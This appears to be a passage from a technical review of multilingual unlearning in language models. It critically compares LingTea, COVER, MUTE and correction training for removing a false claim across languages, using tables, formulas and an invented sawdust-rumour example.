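In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested LingTea on larger models and on facts that the models had certainly learned. They invented 250 people with 20 facts each and translated the facts into 12 languages. They trained Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B on facts about 200 of the people in four languages, then made the models unlearn two, six or ten of those people in the same languages. They tested the models in those four languages and in four others used in neither step.

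LingTea ranked first among four methods in 58 of 84 comparisons in the learning languages and in 72 of 84 in the held-out ones. Hwang and colleagues conclude that unlearning across languages needs methods designed for it. However, the 84 comparisons come from only 12 experiments, each scored on seven measures, four of which are versions of the Knowledge Separability Score. The ranks also don't measure how much each method removed. The next table gives the percentage of questions about the removed people that the models answered correctly in the held-out languages, for the runs with six people.

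| Model | Languages used for learning and unlearning | Before | Best of the other three methods | LingTea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | English, German, Indonesian, Afrikaans | 80 | 78 | 71 |
| Gemma 3 | Chinese, Greek, Macedonian, Thai | 80 | 75 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5 | English, German, Indonesian, Afrikaans | 41 | 33 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 | Chinese, Greek, Macedonian, Thai | 27 | 13 | 5 |

LingTea worked well in Qwen but barely worked in Gemma. In five of the six Gemma experiments, the model still answered 71% to 75.5% of the held-out questions correctly after LingTea. In the two Gemma runs in the table, it also answered 92% and 97% correctly in the languages used for unlearning, so poor transfer was not the main problem.

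The way Hwang and colleagues tuned each method may explain why unlearning removed so little from Gemma. They chose settings that kept the probability of retained answers at about 90% of its original value. A method that damages a model quickly therefore has to stop early, so the benchmark compares how much each method can remove for the same damage. By that standard, LingTea's protection of retained text is an advantage in Qwen. They checked retained answers only in the learning languages, so the tuning could miss damage in the others.

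Hwang and colleagues also looked for patterns by script and by amount of training text. Some patterns held within one model and one set of languages, but none held across all the models and language sets, so a developer can't use script or amount of training text to decide which languages to add to a forget set.

### Choosing languages with COVER

Skow and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. Suppose the developer can afford a forget set in only three languages. Their method, COVER, predicts which three will do most for the languages left out, and it makes the prediction without unlearning anything. The basic version has four steps:

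1. Collect harmless questions and translate them into every language. For TOFU, the researchers used 200 questions about authors the model should remember.
2. Give the model each question in each language and record the activations in every layer at the last token.
3. For each pair of languages, measure how much more similar a question is to its own translation than to any other question.
4. Use these margins to score every possible set of three languages, and choose the set with the highest score.

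Write $a_{s,t}(i,j)$ for the similarity between question $i$ in language $s$ and question $j$ in language $t$, averaged over the layers. The margin for question $i$ is:

$$\delta_{s\to t}(i) = a_{s,t}(i,i) - \max_{j\ne i} a_{s,t}(i,j)$$

If an English question about a library has a similarity of 0.85 with its Farsi translation and 0.71 with the closest other Farsi question, the margin is 0.14. The subtraction is necessary because even unrelated questions have very similar activations. The average margin over all questions, $M_{s\to t}$, measures how well the model matches meanings between the two languages.

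A set of languages $S$ then gets credit for its best member in each language $t$ that it leaves out. With $T$ for the languages left out, the score is:

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max_{s\in S} M_{s\to t}$$

As a small example, suppose a developer can translate the forget set for the sawdust story into two of three candidate languages, and wants to protect users who ask in Dutch or Farsi. (COVER would also count the candidate left out, which this example ignores.) The invented margins are:

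| Candidate | Margin to Dutch | Margin to Farsi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| German | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Arabic | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

English and German have the highest averages, but together they score only (0.34 + 0.14)/2 = 0.24, because both cover Dutch and neither covers Farsi well. English and Arabic score (0.30 + 0.28)/2 = 0.29. German and Arabic are the best pair, at (0.34 + 0.28)/2 = 0.31, even though English is the best single language.

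The full version of COVER replaces this score with a weighted sum of six features, including the margin of the worst-covered language and the variation between languages. Skow and colleagues fitted the weights to the results of 180 earlier sets, so that sets that had removed more would score higher.

### Why the strongest languages can make a weak set

The same thing happened in real models. Of the six languages tested on Qwen3 (English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese), English, Spanish and Chinese removed the most when used alone. But in one comparison of all 20 possible sets of three, unlearning in those three together left 55% of the access in the other languages, the worst result. The best set, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, left 26%, even though Japanese removed the least when used alone.

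Overlap is one likely reason, as in the example. Another is that a ranking of single languages only measures how unlearning in each language affects the claim in the others. If unlearning in other languages hardly affects the claim in Japanese, a forget set that omits Japanese leaves the claim accessible there. Including Japanese fixes this, even if it does little to remove the claim from the other languages.

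### How much COVER helps

Skow and colleagues tested COVER on two new groups of TOFU authors, using English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili. The table gives the residual access in the three languages left out of the forget set, as a percentage of the original access.

| Model and group of authors | Average of all 20 sets | Best set from earlier authors | COVER's set | COVER's reduction |
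|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, A | 39.2 | 32.2 | 28.5 | 27.3% |
| Tiny Aya, B | 36.6 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 26.9% |
| Qwen3, A | 49.9 | 44.3 | 43.2 | 13.5% |
| Qwen3, B | 47.1 | 42.7 | 40.9 | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.2, A | 48.7 | 37.4 | 44.9 | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.2, B | 49.9 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 15.0% |

The reductions of 7.8% to 27.3% are relative to a randomly chosen set. The 7.8% reduction is uncertain because the gain was 3.8 points, with a standard deviation of 6.9 over five training orders. For that group of authors, reusing the set that had worked best on earlier authors removed much more. In Tiny Aya and Qwen3, the basic and full versions of COVER chose the same languages, so the fitted weights contributed nothing. The weights did help on LUME, a benchmark of stories and biographies, where the full version reduced residual access by 21.3% and the basic version by 3.9%.

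The number of languages matters more than which ones the developer picks. In earlier runs on the same six languages, unlearning in English alone left 74% to 76% of the access in the other five, while unlearning in an average set of three left 36% to 47% in the other three. COVER improves on that average but leaves a quarter to a half of the access in the languages it omits.

Written answers improved less than these probabilities suggest. On the set of languages that includes Japanese, models unlearned in COVER's languages fully disclosed the removed fact in 25.2% to 25.7% of answers, compared with 27.3% to 29.4% for control sets. About half of the answers disclosed at least part of the fact. These averages cover all six languages, including the three in the forget set. They may be too low, because the AI judge missed some disclosures, mainly partial ones, when checked against a human reader.

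For Qwen3, unlearning in COVER's languages did no better in written answers than unlearning in English, Spanish and Chinese. With either set, written answers contained the full fact 25.2% of the time, although English, Spanish and Chinese had ranked last of 20 sets by answer probability. A developer who relied on residual access alone could spend effort choosing languages without making any difference that users would notice.

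Skow and colleagues also tried weighting the languages in the forget set differently, based on how similar the changes to the model's parameters would be for harmless text in each language. In Qwen3, with English, Arabic and Chinese, this cut full disclosure from 34% to 26% with no visible harm. In Llama, it cut disclosure from 32% to 26%, but gibberish rose from 6% to 18%. How the weights are calculated may matter little. When they deliberately swapped the weights for Arabic and Japanese in another Qwen3 run, disclosure was 30.9%, compared with 29.6% for the calculated weights and 34.3% for equal ones.

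### The test on news documents

Of these tests, the closest to real misinformation used 100 news web pages that people had translated into eight languages. The models learned the pages and then unlearned some of them in three languages. COVER reduced residual access in the other five languages by 6.1% for Tiny Aya and 2.6% for Qwen3 when the prompt began at the start of a document. The reductions were 2.0% and 0.9% when the prompt began in the middle.

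Skow and colleagues also give the first two gains in points, 4.60 and 2.31, from which the starting levels can be calculated. If 4.60 points is 6.1% of the starting level, an average set of three languages left about 75% of the access in Tiny Aya. The same calculation gives about 89% in Qwen3. With COVER's languages, the models therefore still had about 71% and 87% of their access to the news stories. They were also less accurate than with an average set at reproducing pages they should have kept, by 5.6 points in Tiny Aya and 1.8 in Qwen3 on a 100-point scale of text similarity.

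Long documents may be harder to unlearn than short answers because a prompt can begin at more points in the text. The test also measured how well the models continued a text they had seen, but a user who asks about a rumour wants its central claim. A model could forget an article's wording and still repeat that claim.

All the TOFU models in these tests had learned each fact in all six languages, but a model may have learned a rumour from only one. COVER does not account for this because it uses only harmless text. The language in which a model learned a fact mattered so much in the experiments by Lu and Koehn and by Xiang and colleagues that a developer who knows this language should put it in the forget set first and use COVER to choose the others.

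### Restricting changes to shared layers

Li and colleagues designed MUTE to remove knowledge from every language by changing a layer that all languages share. MUTE first finds layers in which translations have similar activations and in which activations group by meaning more than by language. It then freezes the rest of the model and unlearns in one of those layers. Lizzo and Heck's removal of shared directions has the same aim but works on every layer.

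In Llama 3.1 8B, layers 8 to 23 of 32 met both conditions. Li and colleagues chose layer 9 for RMU and SimNPO, and layer 20 for SLUG, which changes one layer in a single step. They unlearned school chemistry in English, Spanish and Portuguese, as in their tests of layers 2 and 30. The table shows average percentage accuracy across seven languages, first for chemistry and then for history and law. Before unlearning, the averages were 75% for chemistry and 59% for history and law.

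| Method | Early layer | Chosen layer | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 and 22 | 1 and 55 | 74 and 59 |
| SimNPO | 1 and 55 | 0 and 59 | 69 and 58 |
| SLUG | 0 and 0 | 35 and 31 | 75 and 60 |

RMU and SimNPO, applied at layer 9, suppressed chemistry knowledge in all seven languages with little effect on the other subjects. RMU gave almost the same result when the forget set was in German, French and Italian. The suppression transferred across languages far better than Skow and colleagues found with three languages.

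The evidence that the choice of layer caused this transfer is weaker. RMU clearly did less damage in layer 9 than in an early one, but SimNPO did almost as well in the early layer. The comparison with ordinary unlearning in all layers used only gradient ascent, which easily damages models. Running SimNPO on all layers would show whether restricting it to one layer helps.

The results in other models are also mixed. Unlearning in the chosen layer left Qwen2.5 with 16% accuracy on chemistry. Accuracy on the retained subjects, history and law, was 13% in Qwen2.5 and 6% in BLOOM, and it was little better after unlearning in a late layer (14% and 8%). Guessing among four choices should give 25%, so these models were not answering history and law questions properly in any condition, and their scores are weak evidence of what the method preserves.

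Chemistry knowledge is also easier to remove than a rumour in one respect. The retained questions in this test came from unrelated subjects, so a model that stopped answering every chemistry question would pass. But a developer who removes the sawdust claim needs the model to keep answering questions about Holt, bread and food inspections.

Li and colleagues could no longer decode the answers from intermediate layers after unlearning, which they took as evidence of genuine removal. This evidence is especially weak for RMU because RMU scrambles those activations by design. Decoding them would fail even if the later layers could still produce the answers from normal input.

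### Training in a correction

None of these methods aims to teach the model the true answer. Choi and colleagues suggest that editing, which replaces one fact with another, may suit factual knowledge better than unlearning, but they did not test this.

A correction has one clear mathematical advantage, which is that the false answer can never have more probability than the true one leaves over:

$$p(\text{false}) \le 1 - p(\text{true})$$

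If training raises the probability of "they found nothing wrong" to 90% for a German question, the sawdust answer can have at most 10%. This limit applies only to the German question as the developer worded it. The correction changes the probabilities for a Turkish question only as far as the training transfers. Choi and colleagues cite a finding by Xu and colleagues that editing a fact in one language does not carry over to others, so corrections need to be translated too.

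The football rumours in *OFFSIDE* allow a rough comparison on actual misinformation, though only in one language setting. With four of the five methods, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same after unlearning and correction as after correction alone, so unlearning first seems to have added little. The model scored lower with the fifth method, the penalty on changed predictions, which may be partly because it failed to relearn some true facts.

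Correction alone did not remove the rumours either. It left an average score of 8.36 out of 10 over eight true facts and six rumour answers, so the rumour answers must have averaged at least:

$$\frac{14\times 8.36 - 8\times 10}{6} \approx 6.2$$

Partial credit for corrected answers may explain some of that. A correction may also leave related errors in place, as with Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals.

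A developer could combine the two approaches by unlearning the false claim and putting the correction in the retain set. However, the usual penalty on changed predictions would work against the correction, because it keeps the model close to the original, which gave the rumour a higher probability. LingTea's weighting would not prevent this. Suppose the original model gave nine of the correction's ten tokens a probability of 0.9 each, but gave the decisive one, "nothing", only 0.01. Then $\kappa$ is 0.81, and most of the weight goes to imitating a model that predicts "sawdust" at that point. The developer could avoid this by using ordinary training, without the penalty, on the corrections and keeping the penalty for unrelated text.
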